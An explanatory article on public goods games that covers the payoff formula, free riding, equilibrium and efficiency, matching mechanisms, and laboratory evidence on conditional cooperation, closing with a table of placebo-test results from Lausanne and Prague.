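# Public goods games: free riding, cooperation and stability

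## The game and its terms

A public goods game is a situation in which each member of a group decides how much to contribute to something that benefits everyone in the group, including those who contribute nothing. Examples include neighbours sharing the cost of a street lamp and governments cutting greenhouse gas emissions at their own expense. Economists study the game to learn when people will contribute without a tax to compel them. Biologists apply it to organisms that spend energy on something their neighbours can also use.

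In a small example of the game, four players start with 20 tokens each. Each player decides how many tokens to give to a shared project and how many to keep, without knowing what the other three will do. A token kept is worth one token to its owner, while a token given to the project gives 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including the giver. These numbers come from *Public goods game*, a classroom exercise from CORE Econ, a publisher of free economics textbooks. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) used the same numbers in the laboratory.

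If all four players give everything, the project holds 80 tokens and pays each of them 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody gives, each player keeps the original 20. If three give everything and the fourth keeps everything, the project holds 60 tokens and pays each player 24. The three givers end with 24 each, and the fourth ends with 20 + 24 = 44. The fourth player is a free rider, someone who contributes nothing to the shared good and still benefits from it. A free rider is also said to "defect", and a player who contributes is said to "cooperate". A lone giver among three free riders does worst, ending with 8 tokens while each of the others ends with 28.

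The table gives one player's payoff according to how many of the other three give all their tokens (the rest give none).

| Others who give everything | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player keeps everything | 20 | 28 | 36 | 44 |
| Player gives everything | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |

In every column, a player earns 12 tokens more by keeping 20 tokens than by giving them, because giving returns only 8 of them. Giving them also earns the other three players 8 tokens each, or 24 in total.

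### Public goods and the payoff function

Economists define a public good as one that is both non-rival and non-excludable. A good is non-rival if one person's use of it leaves as much for everyone else, and non-excludable if nobody can keep non-payers from using it. A street lamp has both properties and a loaf of bread has neither. An encrypted television channel is non-rival but excludable, because the broadcaster can block people who do not subscribe.

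The good in the example is non-excludable because every player collects 0.4 for each token contributed, whatever that player gave. Whether it is also non-rival becomes clear only when the group grows. If a fifth player joins and everyone still receives 0.4, the good is non-rival, and each token returns 2 tokens to the group instead of 1.6. If the 1.6 is split among five people, each receives 0.32 and the good is partly rival. Ledyard (1993) explains in *Public Goods*, a survey of the experiments up to that time, that experimenters who change the size of a group cannot hold fixed both the return to each player and the return to the whole group. Which one they hold fixed affects how a comparison of small and large groups can be interpreted.

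Few real goods fit the definition perfectly. A road that is non-rival at night, for example, becomes rival at rush hour. James Buchanan's *Pure and Impure Public Goods* described the pure case as one in which additional users come at zero marginal cost, and called the definition "highly restrictive".

The example is one member of a large family of games, which a single formula covers. For player i,

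payoff = e − gᵢ + B(G)

Here e is the endowment, gᵢ is the player's own contribution, G is all players' total contribution, including gᵢ, and B(G) is the benefit each player receives from that total. In the example, e is 20 and B(G) is 0.4G. The 0.4 is the marginal per capita return, m, which is the amount each player receives when anyone, including that player, contributes one more unit. Multiplying m by the number of players, N, gives the multiplication factor, r, which is the group's total return from one unit. In the example, r = 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.

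The formula assumes that all players have the same endowment and get the same benefit, that a token kept is always worth exactly one token, and that only the total contributed matters, not who gave it. In Ledyard's more general set-up, people can differ in their endowments and tastes, and any rule may link the payments to the amount of the good. A model of countries needs to be closer to this version, because countries differ in wealth and in how a warmer climate would affect them.

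### Equilibrium, efficiency and the social dilemma

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Full contribution by all four players is not an equilibrium, since any one of them could stop giving and go from 32 to 44. Nobody giving is an equilibrium, because a player who alone switched to giving everything would fall from 20 to 8, and a smaller gift would also lose money.

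A dominant choice is best whatever the others do, which is a stronger condition than Nash equilibrium. In a game with a Nash equilibrium but no dominant choices, players have to guess what the others will do, and a wrong guess can lower their payoff. A dominant choice removes the need to guess. Keeping every token is dominant in the example, because a player gives up 1 for each token contributed and gets back only 0.4.

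In these games, an outcome is usually called efficient when it maximizes the sum of the players' payoffs. Full contribution yields 4 × 32 = 128 tokens. One free rider among three givers reduces the total to 44 + 3 × 24 = 116, and universal free riding reduces it to 80. Economists also use a weaker standard, Pareto efficiency, which an outcome meets if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. The outcome with one free rider is Pareto efficient, since no other outcome gives the free rider as much as 44. The outcome in which nobody gives is not even Pareto efficient, because all four players would get 32 instead of 20 if everyone contributed fully.

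A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by contributing less, yet all would be better off if all contributed. The example is a social dilemma if we assume, as in the standard economic model Fehr and Gächter describe, that every player cares only about their own material payoff and reasons correctly about how to increase it. Someone who enjoys helping the group, or who hates being the only one to contribute, may have good reason to choose differently even when the token payoffs are the same.

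### Benefit curves

The function B(G) can have several shapes. With constant returns, as in the example, every token adds the same benefit. With diminishing returns, the first tokens add the most, as the first lamp on a dark street helps more than the tenth. With increasing returns, later tokens add the most. A footpath through a forest, for instance, is of little use until volunteers have cleared nearly all of it. A threshold is an extreme case in which contributions produce no benefit until they reach a certain total and then produce all of it at once, as when a bridge can't be built until all the money has been raised.

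Two goods can both be public and still give the players different games, because the kind of game depends on the curve. Suppose the project in the four-player example pays nothing unless it holds all 80 tokens, and then pays 32 to each player. Full contribution still leaves everyone with 32, no contribution still leaves everyone with 20, and the good is as non-rival and non-excludable as before. But a player who keeps 20 tokens while the other three give everything now ends with 20 instead of 44, because the project pays nothing for 60 tokens. Giving everything is now the best response to three others who give everything, while keeping everything is still the best response to three who keep everything. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria and no dominant choice, and full contribution depends on the players' confidence in one another.

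Constant returns do not guarantee a dilemma either. If each contributed token returned 1.2 tokens to every player, contributors would profit from their own contributions and nobody would have a reason to free ride.

The outcome also depends on how the benefit combines with a player's private payoff. Some microbes secrete an enzyme that digests food outside the cell, and neighbouring cells absorb the digested food whether or not they secrete the enzyme themselves. Frank (2010), in *A general model of the public goods dilemma*, multiplies each cell's own success by the group's benefit, whereas the token game adds the two. Cells in a group that produces no enzyme therefore have no success. In a group of N unrelated cells with constant costs and returns, the stable contribution, at which no cell gains by a small change, is 1/(N + 1) of a cell's resources, or one fifth in a group of four. Frank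 then gives the cells some baseline success without the enzyme. On a scale where devoting all resources to the enzyme yields a benefit of 1, a baseline above one quarter reduces the stable contribution in a group of four to zero. He also adds a start-up cost for producing the enzyme, which lowers contributions too.

### Common-pool resources

Fish in the open sea are what economists call a common-pool resource. As with a public good, it is hard to keep anyone from using them, but every fish one boat lands is a fish the others cannot catch. The usual problem is that people take too much, whereas with a public good they contribute too little.

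Ledyard discusses a laboratory version by Walker, Gardner and Ostrom from 1990. A token that a user keeps earns 5 units. A token invested in the pool earns 23 units minus a quarter of the total number of tokens that everybody invests, so each user's investment lowers the return on everyone else's. Suppose four users have 20 tokens each. Their combined earnings are highest when each invests 9 tokens and earns 181 units. But any one of them could then earn more by investing more. In the Nash equilibrium, each invests 14.4 tokens and earns about 152 units.

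Ledyard shows that this game, too, fits the general form of a public goods game. All users get the same return per token, and anyone who holds back raises it for everyone. The two problems therefore share much of their theory, but a user gets more out of a healthy fishery by fishing more, whereas the street lamp shines equally on everyone who walks past.

### Repetition

Many groups face the same choice repeatedly, and players may then weigh what they gain now against what they will lose later. The discount factor, δ, is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. It combines patience with the chance that the game continues. A player who values a token in the next round at 0.95 of a token now, and who sees a 95 per cent chance of a next round, has a δ of about 0.9. For that player, 32 tokens in every round are worth 32 + 0.9 × 32 +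 0.81 × 32 and so on, which adds up to 32/(1 − 0.9) = 320. Twenty tokens in every round are worth 200. The difference of 120 is much larger than the 12 tokens that a free rider gains in a single round, so the prospect of future rounds can sustain cooperation if players respond to what others did before. It does not sustain cooperation among selfish players who know which round is the last. Fehr and Gächter told their subjects that each condition would last exactly ten rounds. Selfish players have no reason to contribute in the tenth round, so nothing they do in the ninth can affect it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

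### Origins

David Hume described the problem in the eighteenth century and proposed government as the solution. He wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each knows what the other intends and sees that the project will fail if he does not do his part. A thousand people can hardly manage it, since each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest.

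The modern definition took shape slowly. In *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, Desmarais-Tremblay traces the first clear English statement of the free-rider argument to a 1939 footnote by the economist Richard Musgrave. Musgrave reasoned that if many people share a cost, one person who pays less barely affects the supply and comes out ahead. Some earlier writers had dismissed people who behave this way as a "pathological" group.

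Paul Samuelson supplied the mathematics in 1954, in a paper two and a half pages long, as Pickhardt notes in *Fifty Years after Samuelson's “The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure”* (2006). Samuelson defined "collective consumption goods" by what economists now call non-rivalry, and derived the conditions for supplying them efficiently. Desmarais-Tremblay credits Musgrave with the first use of the two-part definition, non-rival and non-excludable, in 1969. Mancur Olson extended the free-rider argument to all kinds of collective action in 1965, though later work has qualified his claim about group size. Garrett Hardin's 1968 phrase "the tragedy of the commons" became the popular name for the related problem of shared resources.

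These arguments rested on very little data until experiments began in earnest in the 1970s. Ledyard traces the experiments through several disciplines. In 1972 the economist Peter Bohm reported a test that asked Stockholm residents what they would pay to see a new television programme, under different rules about who would have to pay. Robyn Dawes and fellow psychologists (1977) asked people in groups of about eight to choose privately between a cooperative and a selfish option. The sociologists Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames (1979) telephoned high-school students, who divided tokens between a private and a group account. In 1984 Mark Isaac, James Walker and Susan Thomas had students play ten rounds at computer terminals, in groups of four or ten. Each token contributed to the group returned either 0.3 or 0.75 to each player. Ledyard credits them as the first to identify this marginal per capita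 return as something experimenters should vary and measure in its own right.

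## Constant returns and the dominance of free riding

With constant returns, as in the four-player example, the payoff formula becomes

payoff = e − gᵢ + mG

A player who contributes one more token gives up 1 and gets back m, so that player's payoff changes by m − 1. All N players receive m, so the group's total payoff changes by mN − 1. The game is a social dilemma when the first change is a loss and the second is a gain:

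- m < 1: giving loses money for the giver.
- mN > 1: giving is worth more to the group than it costs.

In the example, m is 0.4 and mN is 1.6, so both conditions hold. In a group of four, they hold for any m between 0.25 and 1. Since mN is the multiplication factor r, the two conditions are equivalent to 1 < r < N, the form that *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) uses.

To see that free riding is dominant, let T be the total that the other players contribute. A player who gives g then earns

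e − g + m(g + T) = e + mT − (1 − m)g

The other players' choices affect the player's payoff only through mT, which the player receives whatever g is. The last term is a loss of 1 − m on each token given, or 0.6 in the example, so giving nothing is best for every value of T. The same is true for every player, so the only Nash equilibrium is for nobody to give.

### Beliefs, promises and mediators

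A selfish player in this game does not need to predict what the others will do. Whatever they do, keeping all 20 tokens earns 12 more than giving them, so it also earns 12 more on average under any set of probabilities. The player's attitude to risk makes no difference either. A cautious player sometimes accepts a lower average payoff for safety, but giving offers none, because it earns 12 less in every case.

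Promises fail for the same reason. Even if the four players agreed beforehand to give everything, each would still gain 12 tokens by breaking the agreement. The agreement would hold if each player first put down a deposit worth more than 12 tokens that they would lose by not giving, but the deposit would change the payoffs and therefore the game.

In some games, players do better if a mediator they trust gives each of them private advice, an idea Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A correlated equilibrium is a rule, known to all the players, for drawing this advice at random so that each player does best by following their advice if the others follow theirs. In one of Aumann's two-player examples, which Forges and Ray (2024) go through in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, each player earns 5 on average by following the mediator's advice, compared with about 4.67 in the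 best Nash equilibrium.

Brandl (2026), in *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium*, states the condition formally. Let p(x, z) be the probability that the mediator recommends action x to player i and the combination of actions z to the others. Then for every player i, every x and every alternative y,

Σ p(x, z) × [payoffᵢ(x, z) − payoffᵢ(y, z)] ≥ 0

where the sum runs over all combinations z. In the linear game, let x be a positive contribution and y a contribution of zero. The difference in brackets is then −(1 − m)x for every z, so the sum is negative if the mediator ever recommends x. In the only correlated equilibrium, the mediator advises everyone to give nothing.

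In a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a weaker concept, players decide whether to bind themselves to the advice before they hear it. This can raise payoffs even where ordinary advice cannot. Forges and Ray describe a game whose only correlated equilibrium pays each player 3, although two players who bind themselves to a suitable random device earn 4 each. Binding doesn't help in the linear game, because a player who refuses to be bound and gives nothing saves 0.6 for every token they would have given under the advice. *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (2022) contains a general proof, for games with very large populations, that a strictly dominant strategy leaves only one coarse correlated equilibrium.

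### Unequal returns

Players may benefit differently from the same good. If player i is selfish and receives mᵢ from each token contributed, that player's decision depends only on mᵢ. The player gives everything if mᵢ is above 1 and nothing if it is below 1. The group gains from each contribution if the individual returns add up to more than 1.

Suppose the four players' returns are 1.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 1.6 as before. The first player gives all 20 tokens and ends with 24. The others give nothing and end with 24, 22 and 22. The group earns 92 tokens, more than the 80 it would have without the project but less than the 128 it would earn if everyone gave all their tokens. One player with a strong interest in the good can thus ensure that some of it is provided, but the others still free ride.

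Unequal wealth does not change the incentive to free ride. A player with 200 tokens and a return of 0.4 loses 0.6 on each token given, just like a player with 20. This result depends on adding the private payoff to the benefit from the good. In Frank's model of enzyme-producing cells, which multiplies the two, cells with more resources contribute more. In a group of four unrelated cells whose resources average 1, a cell with average resources contributes 0.2, a cell with 1.1 contributes 0.3 and a cell with 0.9 contributes 0.1. Each keeps 0.8, so the richer cells contribute all their extra resources even though every cell acts selfishly.

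### The cost ratio and concern for others

A token given costs the giver 1 − m and brings the other players m(N − 1) in total. The cost ratio, κ, is the first amount divided by the second:

κ = (1 − m) / (m(N − 1))

In the example, κ = 0.6/1.2 = 0.5, so the giver loses half a token for every token the others gain. The two conditions for a dilemma, m < 1 and mN > 1, are equivalent to κ > 0 and κ < 1 respectively.

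Suppose a player cares about the others and maximizes their own payoff plus a times the sum of everyone else's. Giving a token changes this total by −(1 − m) + a × m(N − 1), which is zero or more when a is at least κ. In the example, a player is willing to give if they value another person's token at least half as much as their own. Someone who values everyone equally, with a = 1, gives in every linear dilemma. The condition does not depend on what the others contribute, so giving is a dominant choice for anyone whose a is above κ. κ is also the threshold for relatedness in evolutionary models and for the discount factor in repeated games.

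Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, reach the same threshold on a different scale. They ask what share of the group's total payoff must be added to each player's own payoff to make the best outcome for the group a Nash equilibrium. For the linear game, this share is (1 − m)/(mN − 1), which equals 1 in the example. Because the group's total includes the player's own payoff, that payoff then counts twice and each other player's counts once, so the ratio is again 0.5. For a game of overusing a common resource, they find that no finite share is enough, because at the best level of use for the group, a slightly larger catch barely reduces the group's total payoff but still benefits the person who takes it.

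In *Reciprocity*, Sugden (1984) doubts that altruism can explain voluntary giving. If people care about one another's welfare, he argues, then each person's welfare becomes a public good, and everyone is tempted to let others improve it. This objection is weaker when returns are constant, and a token does as much good after others have given as before, than when returns diminish, and each altruist has less reason to give once others have given.

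Raising m makes giving more attractive by lowering the giver's loss and increasing the gain to others. *Private costs and public benefits* (Goeree, Holt and Laury, 2002) separates these effects by letting a token pay one amount to the giver (the internal return) and another to each other player (the external return). With four players and both returns at 0.4, the cost ratio is 0.5. Raising either the external return to 0.8 or the internal return to 0.7 cuts it to 0.25. A selfish player gives nothing in either case. But changing only the external return does not affect the giver's loss, so a player who responds to that change must care about something other than personal earnings.

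A player with a fixed weight a gives either everything or nothing, except when a is exactly κ. *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games* (Anderson, Goeree and Holt, 1998) combines altruism with mistakes. In its model, players can choose any contribution, but they are more likely to choose those they value more. Contributions to the linear game then follow an exponential distribution, and they rise with m even among people whose weights would lead them to give nothing if they made no mistakes.

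### Group size

The effect of adding players depends on which return stays fixed, m or r. The table starts from the four-player example and changes only the number of players.

| Players | Giver's loss per token, m fixed at 0.4 | κ, m fixed at 0.4 | Giver's loss per token, r fixed at 1.6 | κ, r fixed at 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
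| 10 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.62 |

With m fixed, each new member is one more person who benefits, while the giver still loses 0.6. In a group of 40, a player who values another person's token at a twentieth of their own would give. In a pair, κ is above 1 because the two players together get back only 0.8 for each token given. Giving is then wasteful, so there is no dilemma. With r fixed, the giver's share of the 1.6 tokens shrinks as the group grows, and κ rises towards 1/r, or 0.625. Selfish players give nothing in any of these groups.

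The old claim that large groups are bound to fail therefore needs a qualification about how the benefit changes as the group grows. Barcelo and Capraro (2014), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, prove that when m is fixed and people differ in how much weight they put on the group's total payoff, the share who would give rises with group size. They also study a game in which a cooperator pays a fixed cost and the other players split a fixed benefit. The cost ratio is then the same for every group size, so this kind of altruism predicts no effect, yet their subjects cooperated less in groups of eleven than in pairs. Some other motive must have affected the subjects' choices, and Barcelo and Capraro show that adding a dislike of unequal payoffs to the model would account for the decline.

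### Matching contributions

Selfish players may also give if their gifts cause others to give. Guttman (1978), in *Understanding Collective Action*, proposed a two-stage model in which people match one another's contributions. Each player first announces a matching rate, the amount that player will add for every token someone else gives. The players then decide how much to give outright.

Suppose each of the other players promises to add b tokens for every token that one player gives. A single token then brings in b(N − 1) more, and the giver receives m on all of them. The giver at least breaks even if

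m(1 + b(N − 1)) ≥ 1

which rearranges to b ≥ κ. In the example, with b = 0.5, one token draws another 1.5 from the other three players, and the 2.5 tokens return 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 to the giver. If all four players promise to match at 0.5 and each gives 8 tokens outright, each owes a further 0.5 × 24 = 12 in matching contributions. All 80 tokens reach the project and everyone ends with 32.

An outside sponsor could achieve the same by adding 1.5 tokens to every token given. *Cooperation in Threshold Public Projects with Binary Actions* (2021) analyses this kind of matching. It excludes rates so high that a player breaks even on a gift, on the grounds that such a player no longer behaves like one in a normal public goods game.

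If selfish players give whenever they would break even, it is an equilibrium for all four to announce a rate of 0.5. If one player announces zero instead, a token from any of the other three draws only one more token from the other two and returns 0.8 to the giver, so those three give nothing. The player who announced zero then ends with 20 tokens instead of 32. Zero rates for everyone are also an equilibrium, because a lone matcher would have to offer 1.5 tokens for each token given to get the others to give, and would get back only 1. The players therefore need some confidence in one another to reach the better equilibrium.

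Guttman's own result concerned people whose benefit from the good is not linear. According to *Commitment and Matching Contributions to Public Goods* (Boadway, Song and Tremblay, 2006), he showed that the two-stage game leads to an efficient amount of the good, and Danziger and Schnytzer extended this to any number of players in 1991. An efficient amount can still leave someone worse off than without matching. *Participation Constraints of Matching Mechanisms* (Liu, 2014) gives an example with two players whose incomes are 0.75 and 1. Matching raises the public good from 7/12 to the efficient 7/8, but the poorer player has to cut private consumption so much that their utility falls from about 0.340 to 0.328. Lower matching rates could have benefited both players.

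Some laboratory evidence supports the idea. In *Matching behavior and collective action. Some experimental evidence*, Guttman found that subjects' contributions moved together, contrary to the standard theory. Sugden objects that real charities do not use the procedure. Britain's lifeboat service, for example, depends on voluntary gifts but does not ask donors to declare matching rates.

A more basic difficulty is that a promise to match is itself a promise to contribute. Once the other three players have given their 24 tokens, the fourth owes 12 in matching contributions, each of which returns only 0.4. Keeping them gains 12 × 0.6 = 7.2 tokens. A selfish player would break the promise, and the others, foreseeing this, would give nothing. Boadway and colleagues point to unfulfilled aid pledges and broken promises under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, as evidence that nobody can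 take such commitments for granted. Liu adds that direct and matching contributions take time and cannot happen simultaneously, and that no authority above national governments can make them pay. Within a country, a court could enforce a contract to match, or the players could hand their matching money to a third party before anyone gives.

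## Contributions in linear experiments

People who play the linear game for real money give far more than the zero that theory predicts for selfish players. In a single round with the numbers of the four-player example, American online workers gave 52 per cent of their tokens on average (Gächter, Kölle and Quercia, 2022, *Preferences and perceptions in Provision and Maintenance public goods*). If all four players give that share, each ends with about 26 tokens, roughly halfway between the payoffs when nobody contributes and when everyone contributes everything. Students in Prague who played in pairs with an m of 0.75 gave 47 per cent on average, which *De-biasing the Measurement of Conditional Cooperation* (Katuščák and Miklánek, 2025) considers consistent with earlier experiments.

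Contributions fall when people play repeatedly. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, ran six sessions of ten rounds in Zurich, again using the numbers from the example, and average contributions fell in all six. They cite about twenty earlier studies that also found a decline. Not everyone's contributions fall steadily, however. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pooled 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people and classed 21.4 per cent of the people as "Switchers", who go back and forth between contributing and free riding.

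### Restarts and strangers

In *Why Free Ride?*, Andreoni (1988) tested two explanations for why players might give less over time. They might learn that giving loses money, or they might be selfish from the start, give early to encourage the others, and stop when the end is near. Some subjects, the "partners", stayed in the same group for ten rounds, while the "strangers" joined a new random group after every round. The partners gave less than the strangers. This is the opposite of what we would expect if players gave strategically, since strangers had little reason to encourage people they might not meet again.

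Andreoni and Croson report that seventy people took part in two runs, and that Andreoni added a surprise restart to the second. Contributions rose again when the new game began, although someone who had learned that giving loses money would have no reason to resume giving. *Cooperation over finite horizons* describes this restart effect as part of a robust pattern in which contributions jump to a relatively high level after the announcement and then decline again.

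Rachel Croson repeated Andreoni's experiment in *Partners and strangers revisited* (1996). Her results also contradicted simple learning but, unlike Andreoni's, were compatible with strategic giving. In *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, Zelmer (2003) combined 27 studies with 711 groups and found that fixed groups contributed more than groups whose members changed, which is closer to Croson's results than to Andreoni's. She also found that experienced participants contributed less, so experience matters, although the restart effect shows that it cannot be the whole explanation.

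### The return and group size

Contributions in experiments rise with m. Zelmer found a significant positive effect, and Ledyard had already listed marginal payoffs among the factors that strongly affect cooperation. In a group of four, raising m from 0.3 to 0.75 reduces the cost ratio κ from 0.78 to 0.11.

Adding players while m stays fixed also lowers κ, and Barcelo and Capraro tested whether this raises contributions. They recruited people online to play a single round with 10 cents each and an m of 0.5. They assigned 62 people to groups of four, where κ is 0.33, and 66 to groups of 40, where κ is 0.03. People in the large groups gave more, and chance alone would produce such a difference about once in 5,000 experiments.

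Earlier experiments, in which people played repeatedly, gave less consistent results. Barcelo and Capraro cite Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) as finding that contributions rose slightly with group size, Weimann and colleagues (2012) as finding no effect, and another study as finding that contributions fell. Zelmer's pooled estimate of the effect was positive but only weakly significant. On this evidence, people in large groups do not contribute less when each member's return stays the same, and they may contribute more.

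### Conditional cooperation

Many people are willing to give if others do. This is hard to establish from ordinary play, because a player who gives little may be selfish or may simply expect little from the others. In 2001 Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr introduced a way to separate the two, a version of what economists call the strategy method. It asks people in advance what they would do in every possible situation. Fischbacher and Gächter used it in Zurich as follows:

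1. Each student read the rules and answered ten questions about the payoffs. The experiment began only when everyone had answered all of them correctly.
2. Each student chose an ordinary contribution, from 0 to 20 tokens.
3. Each student then filled in a table with 21 rows, one for each average contribution the other three might make, from 0 to 20. In each row the student wrote how much to give in that case.
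4. A random draw picked one member of each group. The other three gave their ordinary contributions, and the chosen member gave the amount in the matching row of the table.

Suppose the other three give 5, 10 and 12 tokens. Their average is 9, so if the chosen member wrote 7 in the row for 9, she gives 7 tokens. Since any row may determine real earnings, a selfish person should write zero in all 21. The students did this only once, so nobody could hope to influence later rounds.

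A conditional cooperator is a person who contributes more when others contribute more. About half of the subjects in the 2001 experiment were conditional cooperators. Among the 140 students in the later Zurich experiment, 55 per cent were conditional cooperators and 23 per cent were free riders, who chose to contribute nothing whatever the others gave. Another 12 per cent were "triangle contributors", whose contributions rose with those of the others up to a point and then fell. The remaining 10 per cent fitted none of these categories.

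Later studies support the broad pattern. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, collected 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and applied the same definitions to all of them. Hausladen and colleagues quote the resulting shares as 61.3 per cent conditional cooperators, 19.2 per cent free riders and 10.4 per cent triangle contributors. People who gave a fixed positive amount whatever the others did were very rare. The mix varies from place to place. FORRT's *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, an entry in a database of replications, describes a Russian study that found a share of conditional cooperators similar to that in the original Swiss study, but a different mix of the other types.

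Simple altruism does not explain these answers, because a person who puts a fixed weight on the others' earnings has the same reason to give in every row. Katuščák and Miklánek list several motives that could make the rows differ, including wanting to repay kindness, following what others do, and disliking being better off than the rest of the group. In the four-player example, a player who keeps everything while the other three give everything ends with 44 tokens, and the others end with 24 each. Giving everything would cost that player 12 tokens and remove the lead of 20. Someone who dislikes the lead enough will give up the 12 tokens. The same person has no reason to give when the others give nothing, because giving everything would leave them with 8 tokens while the others had 28 each.

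The same person may be a conditional cooperator in one game and not in another. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (2022), subjects played eight two-player dilemmas in which one player moved first and the other could respond. Few second movers were conditional cooperators in all eight games, cooperating if and only if the first mover did. Second movers were more likely to cooperate conditionally when they gained less by defecting or when defection hurt the first mover more, both of which lower the cost ratio. Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2024) also had subjects play 64 such games and estimated the weight each person put on others' earnings, which was significantly positive for most.

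### Imperfect matching and the decline

Conditional cooperation could keep contributions steady if people matched one another exactly. Fischbacher and Gächter argue that contributions fall because most people give slightly less than they expect others to give. The students who filled in the tables also played ten rounds, in groups that changed at random after every round. Half of the sessions began with the ten rounds and half with the tables. In each round the students also guessed the average contribution of the other three group members, and earned a small bonus if they were close.

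The table then gives a prediction for every choice. If a student expects the others to give 8 tokens on average and wrote 6 in the row for 8, the prediction is 6. Actual contributions were positively related to these predictions, but students responded to their expectations even more than the tables implied. A student's new expectation was a weighted average of the old one and what the others had just given. Average contributions were below average expectations in almost every round, so expectations kept falling, and contributions fell with them.

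A small calculation shows how quickly contributions can fall. Suppose four players each give 80 per cent of what they expect the others to give, and after each round move their expectation halfway towards what the others just gave. If they start by expecting 12.5 tokens, they all give 10. In the second round they expect 11.25 and give 9, and in the third they give 8.1. Contributions fall by 10 per cent each round and reach 3.9 tokens in round ten, when each player earns about 22.3 tokens, down from 26 in the first. If the players matched their expectations in full, they would give 12.5 tokens in every round.

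Contributions in this example decline without any free riders, which agrees with Fischbacher and Gächter's finding that the decline does not require them. Free riders can also cause a decline. Under the same rule for expectations, if three players fully match what they expect others to give and start at 10 tokens each, while a fourth gives nothing, the three are giving 1.9 tokens each by the tenth round.

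The share of people who match exactly is less clear. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) cite a classification in which 38.8 per cent of participants matched the others' average exactly or almost exactly. According to Hausladen and colleagues, 18.9 per cent were classified in the same scheme as weaker conditional cooperators and 25.8 per cent as maximizing their own earnings. A group can therefore match imperfectly on average even if many of its members match fully.

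### Confusion and learning

The tables reflect people's preferences only if people understand the game. Some researchers argue that much of the giving is a mistake, and that contributions decline as players learn how to earn more. Andreoni estimated in 1995 that roughly half of initial contributions came from kindness rather than confusion.

In most experiments, players see both what the others gave and what they themselves earned, so a decline in contributions could be a reaction to either. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, separated the two by varying what each group's members saw after each round. Some saw only the others' contributions, some only their own earnings, some both and some neither. The 616 participants, in Lausanne, played nine rounds in fixed groups of four, with 20 tokens each and an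 m of 0.4.

Contributions fell faster in groups that saw their earnings, while information about the others' contributions had little or no effect. Players who understand the game can work out their earnings from the contributions, so adding the earnings to the screen should make no difference to them. The most informative comparison is between groups that saw both and groups that saw only contributions, because groups that saw only earnings could still react to one another. For example, a player who gave 10 tokens and earned 26 can calculate that the other three gave 30 in total.

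Games with computers provide a more direct test, since a computer cannot benefit from a gift. In *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022), 845 participants filled in the 21-row table twice, once for a group with three other people and once for a group with three computers that would choose their contributions at random. Participants had to confirm they understood that the other members of the second group were all computers. Average gifts to computers were still 89 per cent as large as gifts to people, and 69 per cent of participants were conditional cooperators with computers, compared with 76 per cent with people. Only 7 per cent cooperated conditionally with people and gave nothing to computers, as someone who understands the payoffs and cares about fairness should.

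A likely explanation is that many people mistake the linear game for one in which the most profitable contribution depends on what others give, as it does in some threshold games. The paper also considers whether people cooperate with computers out of habit. If so, they understood the payoffs, but the tables would still be a poor measure of how much they care about others.

Better instruction reduces the problem but does not remove it. Katuščák and Miklánek report that in 2024, when Wang and colleagues gave subjects quiz questions followed by the correct answers, the share who cooperated conditionally with computers fell to between 15 and 25 per cent. Barcelo and Capraro excluded everyone who could not identify the choice that would maximize their own gain, and group size still affected how much the remaining people gave. That is hard to explain if these people gave only because they misunderstood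 the payoffs.

Gächter and colleagues replied to the confusion argument in another way. They compared the ordinary game with one that starts with all 80 tokens in the project and lets each player withdraw up to 20. Leaving a token in the project has the same effect on payoffs as giving one. Yet people left only 39 per cent of the tokens in the project, whereas others gave 52 per cent in the ordinary game, and fewer people were conditional cooperators in the withdrawal game. In a further experiment with 696 students, they first asked eight paid questions about the incentives. The difference in conditional cooperation remained after they controlled for the answers, so misunderstanding the incentives does not explain it. But the result does not show how much confusion is common to both games.

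### Placebo tests

The table itself may lead people to give conditional answers. Someone who has to write 21 contributions next to 21 rising numbers may conclude that the experimenter expects the answers to rise too. Katuščák and Miklánek tested this with 259 subjects in Prague and tried to make the game as easy to understand as possible. They used pairs instead of groups of four, so each player had only one other person to consider. They gave everyone a printed table of all possible payoffs, ran the experiment on paper and checked each person's quiz answers individually. Each player had 10 tokens, and each token contributed returned 0.75 to each player, so κ was 0.33.

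Some subjects filled in eleven tickets, one for each amount from 0 to 10 that the other player might have given. Others filled in the same tickets for a number from 0 to 10 that the experimenters would draw at random. The second version serves as a control. Because the number was unrelated to the other player's contribution, anyone who gave more when it was higher could not have been responding to the other player. Within each version, half the subjects had to fill in the tickets, while the rest could instead name a fixed contribution or let chance pick one from a range. The table combines the results with those from the experiment with computers.

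| What subjects could respond to | Conditional cooperators | Free riders |
|---|---|---|
| Lausanne: contributions by three people | 76% | 10% |
| Lausanne: contributions by three computers | 69% | 17% |
| Prague: partner's contribution, tickets required | 65.0% | 20.0% |
| Prague: random number, tickets required | 28.6% | 24.3% |
| Prague: partner's contribution, tickets optional | 39.7% | 36.5% |
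| Prague: random number, tickets optional | 4.6% | 36.4% |

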